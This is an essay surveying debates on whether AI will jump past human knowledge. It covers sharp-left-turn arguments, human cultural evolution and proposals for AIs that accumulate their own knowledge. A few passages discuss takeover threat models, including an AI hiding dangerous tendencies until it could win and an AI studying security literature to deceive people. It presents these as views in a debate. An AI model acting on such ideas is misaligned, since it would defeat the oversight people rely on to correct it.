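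But if so much human work follows formulas, a machine that has learned nearly all of them could do a good deal of it, perhaps including routine science. Shalizi himself observes that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things no individual mind could, and he leaves open whether language models might as well. He also points out that developers can train a model towards something other than the patterns in its text, and calls the possibilities "huge". This concession matters because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution that nobody has ever written down, provided a verifier can check it. The model attempts problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results.

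In the latest version of the argument, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue in *AI as Social Technology* that training a statistical model to do well on average makes it better at common situations at the expense of unusual ones, including anything genuinely new. They cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who found that software for analysing public comments is good at grouping them by theme but poor at spotting the one that raises a new problem. The trade-off is real, but it only means that a model handles rare cases worse than it could have if its training had favoured them, and a better model can still improve at both common and rare cases.

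### What each version predicts

These arguments make different predictions, so the same evidence can refute one and leave another standing.

| Source of the argument | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong question | Progress is fast up to the human frontier and slower soon after | Models pass the frontier in many fields without slowing down |
| Sutskever | Pretraining on more human text brings smaller gains until someone finds a better method | Pretraining keeps bringing large gains with little new text |
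| Yiu and colleagues | Models need more than text and images to innovate as children do | Models trained only on text and images reliably work out unfamiliar causes |
| Farrell and colleagues | Scaling up current designs does not produce agents that can investigate the world | Larger versions of current designs form and test new ideas with little human help |
| Farrell and Shalizi | Statistical models stay weaker on rare and new cases than on common ones | The gap between common and new cases closes |

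The last row follows from Farrell and Shalizi's statistical argument, but it isn't their forecast, since they say they are not trying to predict the future. The AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems in 2026 are strong evidence against any version of this view in which models cannot get far past human knowledge. The proofs don't refute Sutskever, who expected new methods to take over from pretraining. They also don't settle what a model could do with text alone, because mathematics has verifiers and developers can train models on the results.

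## Defences of the sharp left turn

When Soares described the sharp left turn in 2022, he mentioned but did not answer the reply that humans may simply have invented culture. Pope developed that reply into a full argument the next year, and several people then criticised it. Some dispute his account of human evolution, while others accept most of it and argue that AI could still make a jump of its own. Not all of these critics believe Soares's forecast. Jan Kulveit, who mostly criticises the biology, shares Pope's doubts about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution.

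### Did other animals waste what they learned?

Pope claims that almost everything an animal learned died with it until humans found a way to pass it on. Kulveit rates this somewhere between speculative and wrong. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers influence their offspring before birth through hormones, and beavers leave dams for later generations. Passing on information is so useful that natural selection has produced ways of doing it many times. Kulveit therefore finds it suspicious that an enormous gain from doing so would have remained available until humans came along.

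One of Kulveit's examples is the mirror neuron, a brain cell that fires both when a monkey does something and when it sees another animal do the same. About 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex behave this way. He concludes that monkeys could already copy a great deal, and that they didn't copy more because it wasn't worthwhile. The inference is shaky, since a cell might respond to another animal's action without helping the monkey learn that action.

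Pope replied that these other channels were already carrying about as much as they could. Suppose genes add 1 unit of useful information per generation, and parents also pass on a fixed 1,000 units by example. After 1,000 generations an animal has 2,000 units, but the total still grows by only 1 unit per generation. If culture adds another 100 units per generation that later generations keep, the total after 1,000 generations is 102,000 units.

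Pope's reply leaves open why the limit disappeared in humans alone. Kulveit thinks something else may have changed first and made learning from others more valuable. Fire is one candidate, because cooking reduces the energy people spend on digestion, and language is another. Jacob Cannell argued that without language the other channels couldn't carry general knowledge about the world, so they hardly matter. Kulveit answered that this supports his case, because language is more like new software than like more data. Old telephone lines could always carry much more than a voice call used, and a modem at each end made that capacity available at once. Apes may be similar, since people seem able to teach them some sign language that they never invented in the wild.

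Kulveit also imagines a world in which an ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises its fitness by 50 per cent. That is only about as much information as 16 typed characters, so an animal would need very little capacity to pass the spell on, but finding it among more than 10³⁸ possibilities would be hard. If 1 animal in 10,000 had the spell and its descendants kept it, half the population would have it after about 23 generations. Nobody could have predicted this by measuring how well the animals learned or taught.

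Culture might have been a discovery of this sort. Kulveit describes it as a second evolutionary search, which began once people copied each custom more than once on average, so that customs could spread like an infection. The search ran in many brains at once, outlasted each of them, and soon found fire, trade and better ways to communicate. He isn't sure how this would apply to AI, but he thinks a jump would be more likely if AIs could start such a search.

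Pope answered that unused learning need only be one of several conditions for a jump, which might also have required a favourable environment and a life on land. But if every jump needs a large store of unused learning, and AI has no such store, the other conditions make no difference. Kulveit objected that Pope's idea of an unused resource was becoming very broad, and asked whether the energy in firewood counted. That seems a fair complaint, because the spell works without any store of lost learning. Still, Kulveit shows only that nobody can rule out a lucky find for AI, not that one is likely.

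Looking at people today can't settle whether an unusual human trait caused culture or resulted from it, because about ten thousand generations of living with culture have reshaped human genes. Kulveit points out that chihuahuas are very different from wolves, but not because their ancestors were unusually loyal. Archaeological and genetic evidence about what changed first is more useful.

### Would AI research repeat the human jump?

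In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz focuses on the two routes to fast progress that Pope leaves open: AI doing AI research and AI looking for its own training data. He argues that both are close to what Pope says caused the jump in human capabilities. The first resembles people working out how to train other people, and the second resembles people preparing material to teach their children. If these activities caused the human jump, Mowshowitz sees no reason why they should do less for AI.

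He asks what would happen if an AI became as good as a human researcher but worked faster and in many copies. Labs might automate one job at a time, so the whole speed-up wouldn't arrive at once. But cultural transmission has lasted tens of thousands of years, farming millennia and industrial civilisation centuries, so a change that took a few years would continue that pattern. He also doubts that the gains would stay within one field, because humans repeatedly got past obstacles in one area with abilities they had gained in another.

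Pope replied in a comment on the essay that the comparison should depend on how a shared cause works in each setting, not on how much the settings resemble each other. He considers the resemblance low for AI research and moderate for gathering data. In both evolution and AI, he argues, a more powerful learning process that runs for longer makes more progress. For AI, this predicts that the existing trend will continue. For human evolution, it predicts an enormous jump, because culture suddenly released about nine orders of magnitude more learning.

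Nine orders of magnitude is close to Pope's original estimate of 1.2 billion brain updates per generation, which didn't allow for how little people pass on. With that allowance, his estimate falls to about five orders of magnitude. He doesn't expect any developer to increase its computing power by even that much in one step.

He adds that a fast takeoff isn't by itself a sharp left turn, whereas Mowshowitz had called a takeoff within a few years sharp enough. Mowshowitz's argument is a good reason to expect a fast takeoff but a weaker reason to expect a break in the trend, because labs that automate research in stages would get some warning from each stage. At that speed, the warning might be a few months.

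### How much one case can prove

Mowshowitz also objects to the idea that a case stops being evidence once it has been explained. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, most people would count that as evidence against the sharp left turn. Observing the opposite should therefore count at least a little in its favour.

Pope answers with probabilities. Let *T* be the claim that learning systems in general tend to make such jumps, and *J* the fact that humans made one. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, gives

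odds of *T* after seeing *J* = odds of *T* before × P(*J* if *T* is true) / P(*J* if *T* is false).

Both sides can agree that the human jump was almost certain if *T* is true. On Pope's reading, Soares thinks it would have been very unlikely otherwise, so it is strong evidence for *T*. Pope thinks culture would have produced it anyway, so it is no evidence at all. Someone who starts with a 20 per cent belief in *T* should end up as follows:

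| Chance of the human jump if *T* is false | Belief in *T* afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 20 per cent |

Pope calls the gradual history that Mowshowitz imagines nearly impossible, which puts him in the last row. His position is consistent, but it requires near certainty that culture was enough to cause the jump. Kulveit's objections make that certainty hard to justify, as does the fact that Richard Ngo split his own probability among three explanations. The middle rows look more reasonable, and in those rows human evolution is weak evidence for the forecast.

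They disagree in the same way about Pope's hypothetical carmaker, which uses landmines as hubcaps. Mowshowitz says that if a leading carmaker did this, people should trust other companies less. Pope replies that alien clowns run the carmaker in his example, so whatever made them do it has no bearing on other companies.

Pope does draw conclusions about AI from the human brain, because brains learn more like AI systems than evolution does. He concludes, for example, that some designs must need far less data than GPT-4 did, since brains need far less. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI development has no other large waste to eliminate. If someone found such a design, it might suddenly get much more out of text that earlier models had already been trained on.

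### Producing ideas, choosing them and building on them

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes argues that progress has three parts, which he calls generation, selection and open-ended accumulation, and that Pope explains only the first. Generation is producing and sharing ideas, selection is choosing the good ones, and open-ended accumulation is continuing to build on them. Natural selection works the same way, with new variations building on earlier ones that succeeded. An AI that can only generate and share ideas is still very useful to a person who does the selecting and building. Without that person, it can produce large amounts of nonsense, such as the misleading AI pictures that have turned up in search results.

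To show the three parts working together, Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data. AIs can do something similar with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but people relied on discernment to build up mathematics long before such programs existed. Byrnes stresses that discernment improves with practice, even without outside confirmation. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck felt like "a dumb ox" beside quicker colleagues, but his sense of which ideas were sound helped him rebuild much of the foundation of his field.

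Pope does discuss selection in the same comment on Mowshowitz's essay. A model produces many outputs, a judge (a person, a program or a version of the model itself) scores them, and developers train the next model on the best. Suppose 1 output in 100 is good, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad. If each new model produces good and bad outputs in the proportions the judge accepted, the share of good outputs rises to 15 per cent after one round, 77 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three.

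This works only while the judge stays accurate. Pope expects that in most fields the scores will eventually stop reflecting quality, and further rounds will not help. Fields with a verifier, such as chess, are the exception. He says the world would look extremely different if science or military strategy had one.

Both men think selection is essential, but they disagree about how far a learner can advance with a fallible judge. The history of science favours Byrnes, since scientists were often wrong and still made a lot of progress. He imagines a sceptic replying that subjects without an outside check, such as moral philosophy and economics, have hardly progressed in fifty years. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but overstated. If the sceptic is even half right, an AI with human discernment would improve much faster in some fields than in others, whereas the sharp left turn is a forecast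 of a jump in nearly all fields at once.

Byrnes also disputes Pope's suggestion that an AI might take off by rapidly gathering new data. He compares experiments to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others with the same number of measurements, because they can discern which experiment to run and what the result means. In his own field, neuroscience, he often finds that the data he needs has already been published but nobody has analysed it well. Counting an AI's experiments would therefore be a poor way to judge how far it had gone beyond human knowledge.

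In early 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models lacked the full combination to any significant degree. He acknowledged that they could judge ideas, and pointed out that OpenAI's o1 often noticed its own mistakes. But these corrections didn't outlast the conversation, whereas a person who finds an error can drop the belief for good, and a new textbook leaves out the old one's errors.

He also wrote that AI hadn't yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, and joked that this might have changed in the past few hours. The proofs of 2026 have made that remark out of date, but direct tests of models' judgement are a better guide than proofs are to their discernment in fields without a verifier.

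### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training, so he offers a different one. In his version, a minor goddess called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that can learn, a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tests them in Africa, then leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, she finds people eating ice cream, playing video games, using contraception and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

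In this comparison, Ev is an AI developer, and a human lifetime of learning is the training of an AI. Human brains have barely changed while people have improved their abilities by themselves, without new data or better methods from outside. Language models, by contrast, had improved because humans kept making them larger and training them differently. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the change to AIs that can keep learning as humanity did. He says this is separate from AI doing AI research, which would be like early humans breeding cleverer descendants.

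Byrnes also uses the story to reply to the claim that the jump happens only once. He is confident that if Ev went away for another 100,000 years, she would be even more surprised the next time. But this is compatible with the one-time argument, which allows for endless progress after the jump. Ev is surprised partly because she was away so long. Farming appeared only in about the last tenth of the period, and if she had checked every generation, she would have seen little change for most of it.

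Developers can check on their systems far more often than Ev did, which Byrnes counts as a real difference. He doubts it will last, because people will eventually build AIs that work things out too quickly and independently for anyone to follow each step. Cannell and the researcher Katja Grace have argued that Ev should be fairly content, since humans have survived and still have children. Byrnes replies that a fictional goddess could have wanted any number of things. He is worried because she designed people's drives in full detail and still couldn't predict what they would want.

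### When everything a model has read becomes useful

The commenter who imagined copies of a 12-year-old reading the whole internet used the idea to argue against Pope. The commenter accepts that humans pulled ahead because of culture, but doubts that AI has already got the full benefit of it. If models cross a threshold of understanding, everything they have read could suddenly become far more useful, and the gain could be larger than it was for early humans, because models have much more to draw on.

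The scientific revolution is the commenter's second example of a break in human history. People can follow a tradition without knowing why it works, as manioc cooks did, but science requires at least some people to understand what they are doing. Similarly, a child at some point stops absorbing whatever is around and starts choosing what to learn, which improves later choices. After years of such choices, two pupils who scored 95 and 100 per cent in a school test can end up very far apart.

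The commenter suggests that the threshold comes when an AI can build one insight on another reliably enough that the results don't deteriorate. Arithmetic shows how a steady improvement could have a sudden effect. If a piece of reasoning fails whenever any step is wrong, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through it is as follows:

| Chance that each step is right | 20 steps without a mistake | 100 steps without a mistake |
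|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent | 90 per cent |

Someone who tested only 100-step problems would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, which they would have seen coming if they had also tested shorter problems. A threshold of this kind could make a model useful in new ways very quickly, but it wouldn't necessarily surprise careful developers.

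One reply is that developers can already use their models to filter training data or write more of it. This spreads the benefit of better judgement across successive models, so no later model gets it all at once. The reply answers the version of the argument in which an AI learns to tell good text from bad. It is less convincing for an AI that learns to connect results across thousands of papers, because a filter can keep all those papers without detecting the connection.

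According to the same reply, understanding science may not be enough. Many fairly intelligent people know how scientific reasoning works and try to use it, yet a brilliant mathematician easily outdoes them. An AI that understood scientific reasoning might therefore gain no more from it than those people do.

### Systems at or above human level

Another critic, commenting on the announcement of Pope's prize, thought Pope had made a decent case about the training methods of 2023. But those methods produced systems well below human level, and the critic said the sharp left turn concerns systems at or above human level. At that level, even a small, gradual improvement might be dangerous. An AI could spend a few hours reading about neuroscience, psychology and computer security and pick up the few insights it needed to deceive people.

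Pope replied that his essay does consider more capable systems. Its two routes to fast takeoff would probably need AI at human level or higher, and he argued that people could manage both routes. The critic objected that Pope tests whether alignment techniques survive new training methods, but not whether they survive an AI that can study them and find bugs in them. This is a gap in Pope's case. But if weaker models provide no evidence, defenders of the forecast have to rely more on the human example, which Pope disputes.

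### What Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. In a section of the supplement titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they compare intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.99 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 7 after 500 rounds, but if each produces 1.01, they grow to about 145,000. A little more uranium can raise the average from 0.99 to 1.01 without changing how the reaction works.

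Defenders of the sharp left turn point to human evolution. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times as large, and although they grew gradually, an enormous gap in ability opened up. Language models have grown far more, from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate. That is about five fourfold increases in a row. The models improved greatly, but no single fourfold increase opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans, so greater size alone evidently doesn't guarantee a threshold beyond which ability jumps.

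Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know what the human threshold was. They also concede to the one-time argument that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, even if they were for humans, because AI had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest AI may lack other things, such as long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, or the ability to build better AIs. Their case therefore depends less on evolution, but it is also less specific, because they can't say what is missing or how much it would add.

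They even share some of Pope's doubts about comparing training with natural selection. In the supplement's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they write that natural selection had to fit what it learned into a genome of about 750 megabytes, at a handful of bits per generation, whereas training can put far more into a model. They offer what they call a wild guess that this gave the models of 2024 a vast collection of fairly shallow patterns. Llama 3.1, for example, performs only about 500 steps in sequence for each word fragment it writes, and has to write out its reasoning to go further. In August 2025 they already found newer models less shallow. If their guess is right, a model with more depth could make better use of patterns it already had, much as in the threshold argument.

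Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that human data limits AI to human ability. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, also from the supplement, they imagine an AI that learns to predict what the astronomer Tycho Brahe will write in his journal. Brahe recorded where Mars appeared each night but never worked out the laws of its motion. An AI that discovered those laws would predict his entries better than Brahe could have. An AI trained to imitate humans could therefore surpass them in principle, though it might learn only a rougher rule. They acknowledge that models trained on orbits had failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

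Their case for danger no longer depends on a sudden jump in capability. They say AI will eventually surpass people whether it improves quickly or slowly, and that a possible threshold mainly makes it urgent to act early. In the supplement, they argue that developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, and must hope the results still hold once it is strong enough. Similarly, a town that makes a resident its pretend dictator while his neighbours can still stop him learns little about how he would behave with an army.

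In a reply to *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher expects many generations of AIs, each slightly more powerful than the last, so dangerous tendencies should cause visible failures long before any AI could take over. Others in the discussion answered that a capable AI would hide such tendencies until it could win, and that even if progress is gradual, alignment must still work the first time it really matters.

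A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay presenting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case, thinks speed matters more than this allows. In the commenter's view, three years of work with AIs near human level would make it much harder to say whether a takeover was likely. The one-time argument is therefore still relevant to the danger, because without a jump people would probably have more time to find and correct failures.

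## The case that AI could build up a store of knowledge of its own

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Patel put Pope's argument to Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. Patel said that humans spent about 50,000 years building up shared knowledge before they began to farm, but language models get that knowledge without having to build it up themselves. Karpathy answered "Yes and no". He thought models had no culture of their own and that this was holding them back. He added that they may have no incentive to create any because people give them so much.

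His answer is relevant to a loss that Pope's argument leaves out, which is that what a model works out for a user usually disappears. AIs may therefore still be unable to accumulate their own discoveries, as human ancestors were before culture. Human culture would then be only the first stock of knowledge they draw on, and knowledge made by AIs could become a second.

### What Karpathy thought was missing

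Karpathy's simplest version of an AI culture is a giant scratchpad that a model edits for itself as it reads and works. A model could also write a book for other models to learn from. He also wanted language models to improve through self-play, as AlphaGo did by competing with copies of itself. One language model could write harder and harder problems for another to solve. He had not seen anyone convincingly demonstrate either culture or self-play in language models.

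He put this down to the models' immaturity and called them "savant kids". They had memorised a great deal and could write text that looked good, but he didn't think they really knew what they were doing. He was judging the models of 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

Within six months Karpathy had built small versions of some of this himself. *LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026) describes a set of linked notes that a model writes and maintains. In most systems that let a model consult documents, the model searches for relevant passages, answers the question and then starts from scratch with the next one. In Karpathy's design, the model reads each new source once, revises perhaps 10 to 15 pages of notes and marks where the source contradicts them. It can also save a good answer as a new page, so later questions build on earlier ones.

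People still choose the sources and ask the questions, and most of the notes reorganise what people have already written. One commenter asks what would stop a model's inventions from slowly becoming accepted facts as it rewrites its own pages. Another commenter's version stops whenever a new source flatly contradicts an existing page and waits for a person to resolve the conflict. That person supplies the discernment that Byrnes thinks an AI would need to have itself.

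Karpathy's other project, autoresearch, produces knowledge that nobody had before. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an AI agent spent two days changing the code that trains a small language model and testing each change. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, training became 11 per cent faster. Critics pointed out that labs had automated such searches for years, but the older systems mostly tried random variations, while this agent could read research papers and learn from its previous experiments.

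Karpathy's next aim is to imitate a research community, with many agents exploring different ideas at once. Others began trying this almost immediately. VentureBeat describes a network on which 35 agents ran 333 experiments in one night without supervision. Such a network is closer to a culture than a single agent keeping notes is, though the approach works only where someone can quickly score the results.

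### How much copies of a model can share

Geoffrey Hinton thinks AIs have a large advantage in passing on what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) contrasts digital computers with hardware whose knowledge depends on the quirks of one machine. When such a machine breaks, its knowledge is lost unless a younger machine has already learned to imitate it, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

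No two brains are wired alike, so a list of the connection strengths in one person's brain would be useless to another person. A digital model's connection strengths, or weights, work on any suitable computer. Developers can copy them exactly and rebuild the model if its hardware is destroyed. They can also train thousands of copies on different material and then average the weights, so that every copy gains something from what the others learned.

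In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton gave rough figures for how fast people and copies of a model can share information. A sentence contains about 100 bits, and people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second, while copies of a model can exchange trillions. At 10 bits a second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to recite a trillion weights, even if each weight took only one bit.

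Hinton concluded that AIs are billions of times better than people at sharing information. His figures imply a factor of at least 100 billion, while the abstract of a lecture he gave the same month, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, says millions. The factor measures bits sent, not useful knowledge gained, and that matters more than its exact size. "Soak the grated root before you boil it" takes a few seconds to say, and it can save a listener from years of poisoning because the listener already knows what roots and boiling are. AIs could share a trillion slightly altered weights without passing on any discovery as valuable.

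Averaging also works only between copies of exactly the same network, so a later model with a different design can't inherit knowledge this way. And it can dilute rare discoveries. Suppose one copy in a thousand learns to raise the strength of a connection from 2.4 to 2.5, and the others leave it at 2.4. The average is 2.4001. A written note would pass on the discovery in full, even to a model with a different design.

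When developers train a model, they already combine what many copies of it learn. According to the Bristol abstract, this is one reason chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. So Hinton's argument largely explains how models absorbed human culture so quickly, a benefit already included in the one-time harvest argument. It would support the idea that AI could build up its own store of knowledge if copies also kept learning while they worked and then pooled the results.

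### Where a model's discoveries could be kept

A calculation by Patel illustrates how differently notes and weights store knowledge. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments, so its finished weights hold only about 0.07 bits per training token. When the model processes a text to answer a question, it builds up about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, some 35 million times as much.

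Karpathy compares the knowledge in a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. A model answers questions about a chapter far better when it is given the chapter to read than when the book was only in its training data. This is a reason to keep AI discoveries as notes, although a model can hold only so much in working memory at once and must first find the right notes.

People disagree about whether AIs need a new method of learning before they can accumulate knowledge. Patel considers continual learning, the ability to keep learning from one task to the next, a major missing piece. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that it is so distinct, since developers could in theory put everything relevant into working memory. He also says they had made little effort to build anything better. The history of writing offers some support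 for his view, because writing let people accumulate far more than they could remember without any change to how brains learn.

### Learning from experience instead of human data

Better storage helps little if AIs have nothing new to store. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that new knowledge will come mainly from AIs acting in the world and learning from the results. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Like Sutskever, they think useful human data is running out, and they add that it can't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered. AIs therefore need a source of data that improves as they do, rather than a fixed collection.

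One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton also want AIs to learn from the measured consequences of their actions instead of from human judgements made in advance. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, so a strategy that the raters don't recognise as good earns no reward, a limit that Silver and Sutton call an "impenetrable ceiling". They would rather ask people whether a cake tasted good than ask an expert to judge the recipe. Similarly, a teaching program could learn from exam results, and a program that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength.

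In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton illustrate why contact with the world matters by imagining AIs trained on human reasoning from different periods. An AI trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton argue that an AI that can't do the same becomes an "echo chamber" for what people already believe.

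Hinton puts more trust in reasoning alone. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, his published conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he describes how AlphaZero trains its intuition. One network judges positions and another suggests moves. The program works through what would follow, and if a promising move keeps leading to defeat, it corrects the network that suggested it. Hinton thinks language models can similarly reason from their beliefs and learn from the contradictions they find. A five-year-old who believes there is a biggest number can discover the mistake the same way, by adding one to it.

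He says this works very well in "closed worlds" such as chess and mathematics. Elsewhere, avoiding contradictions is not enough, because someone who attributes every storm to an angry spirit can be consistent. Only observation can correct that mistake. Silver and Sutton therefore have the better argument on most scientific questions, although Byrnes's point about neuroscience still applies, because a good reasoner may learn a lot from measurements people have already made.

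Silver and Sutton's best examples also come from games and mathematics. They acknowledge that earlier programs of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended problems. They expect this to change now because AIs can operate computers and laboratory equipment, and because there are many things in the world to measure. But a measurement can be a poor guide to what people want. For example, a teaching program could raise exam results by drilling pupils on likely questions. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count, which brings back a small amount of human judgement.

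David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is a powerful enough foundation for AI that learns mainly from its own experience. Five months later, Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that the full power of experience would require continual learning and meta-learning, or learning how to learn, "which we don't yet have", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025).

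Experience alone doesn't produce culture. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, yet dogs have never built up a stock of knowledge. Each agent they describe learns over its own long lifetime, but they say little about how one agent's discoveries would reach another.

### Three conditions for a second overhang

For knowledge made by AIs to become an overhang, and so make a sudden jump possible, three conditions must hold.

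To build up a store of knowledge of their own, AIs must produce knowledge that humans lack. The proofs of 2026 did this in mathematics, and autoresearch does it on a small scale in engineering. Hinton expects much more, because a model has to fit a vast amount of knowledge into relatively few connections, so it has to find what different things have in common. When he asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, it answered that both are chain reactions, because a hotter heap produces heat faster and more neutrons produce neutrons faster. He infers that models have noticed many analogies that people never have, though physicists already knew this one. He also allows that training on human data might somehow keep AI from becoming much smarter than humans. The section on models trained only on old texts and the section on self-play and automated search examine how far AIs can get beyond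 what people knew.

The knowledge must also survive in a form that later models can use. Karpathy told Patel that a model asked to reflect on a book chapter ten times produces nearly the same text each time, and that training on such repetitive text makes models worse. This would seriously hinder a culture in which models write for other models. Mowshowitz suspects developers could solve the problem with more effort. The section on whether knowledge passes from model to model covers the experiments.

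Finally, the knowledge must pile up before AIs use it. If each discovery immediately improves the next piece of work, progress may be very fast, but no unused store builds up. In Autoresearch, Karpathy built up a miniature store by collecting 20 improvements on a small model before applying them to a larger one, and their combined effect was modest. A bigger store could form if models left behind huge numbers of notes that none of them could yet combine, which might happen if Karpathy was right about the models' immaturity. A more capable model could then benefit from all the notes at once. The section on whether new knowledge would arrive as a jump or as steady growth estimates how large such a store could become.

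Karpathy doesn't expect a jump, and thinks economic growth will stay at around 2 per cent a year. When Patel said that billions of AI workers could raise it to 20 per cent, Karpathy described this as an overhang of undone intellectual work, which is different from a store of unused knowledge, and said he didn't find the idea intuitive. He regards AI that helps engineers build better AI as a continuation of what search engines and programming tools already do. Pope doesn't think either of his two routes to fast progress draws on a store of lost learning, so AIs would have to create any second overhang themselves.

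## Did culture or cognition cause the human jump?

The one-time argument assumes that most of the gap between humans and other apes comes from accumulated knowledge rather than individual intelligence. Anthropologists and psychologists were arguing about this long before anyone applied it to AI. The main participants accept that culture matters, but they disagree about whether our ancestors needed better minds before culture could accumulate or got better minds because it accumulated.

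### The collective brain

In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich (2023) argues that people survive on inherited know-how rather than their own intelligence, and he uses an 1854 expedition as an example. Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 Americans into the rainforest of Panama, ignoring the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. When their fishhook broke, the men could no longer catch fish, and they failed to make the hooks, spears and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and survived mainly on palm nuts, which damaged their teeth. Howler and spider monkeys, with far smaller brains, were thriving in the same forest. Six of the men had died by the time a British survey team arrived with Cuna guides.

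The story shows that intelligence isn't enough. Intelligence still matters, though, because a chimpanzee raised among the Cuna would not have built a canoe either.

In Henrich's theory, people can inherit and improve skills without understanding why they work, as manioc cooks did. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to corn meal, which releases niacin and prevents pellagra, a deadly vitamin deficiency. When researchers asked about the ash, the cooks said it was just their custom. Understanding often comes later, as with steam engines, which worked before anyone had a theory of heat. Henrich calls a population of people who learn from one another a collective brain, and argues that larger and better connected populations accumulate knowledge faster.

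A model he published in 2004 shows how numbers could matter. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. But copies vary, with a spread β, and occasionally a pupil surpasses the teacher. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second grows with *N*, because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional pupil whom everyone in the next generation can copy. The two cancel when *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577). A population needs about 83 learners to keep the skill if the typical loss is five times the spread, about 616 if it is seven times, and about 4,550 if it is nine times. So a skill that is only somewhat harder to copy needs far more people to sustain it.

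The model explains how culture grows or shrinks, but not how our ancestors began to accumulate it. Like chimpanzees, they started with too little culture to make learning it worthwhile, and larger brains also used a lot of energy. Henrich describes this start-up problem as a valley that our ancestors had to cross, in which small steps towards culture left an animal worse off. He thinks they crossed it well over a million years ago because ecological conditions changed, not because a new gene appeared. Genetic changes followed once there was more to learn.

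Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, put more weight on how people lived. Hunter-gatherers share camps with people they aren't related to, move often between camps and divide tasks, so a learner meets many possible teachers. On this account, accurate copying and teaching evolved as adaptations to that way of life. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal issue, describes modelling by Denton and colleagues in which several separate barriers limit cultural accumulation, which may explain why it is so rare.

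All these explanations are hard to test, because little evidence remains of what caused an event that long ago. But they suggest that the step into culture could have happened without a leap in intelligence. They also suggest that it happened because several conditions happened to coincide, which makes it a poor basis for predicting anything about other kinds of learner.

### What toddlers can do that apes can't

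Young children should outperform other apes on all tasks if humans are simply more intelligent, but only on social tasks if humans are mainly better at learning from others. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Each took the same 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours in total.

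The physical tasks included tracking a reward as an experimenter moved it between cups, choosing the larger of two quantities, and using a rattling sound to locate food. In the social learning task, the subject watched someone solve a simple problem whose solution wasn't obvious, then tried it. The theory of mind tasks tested whether subjects followed a person's gaze and understood what someone was trying and failing to do.

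| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 per cent | 68 per cent | 59 per cent |
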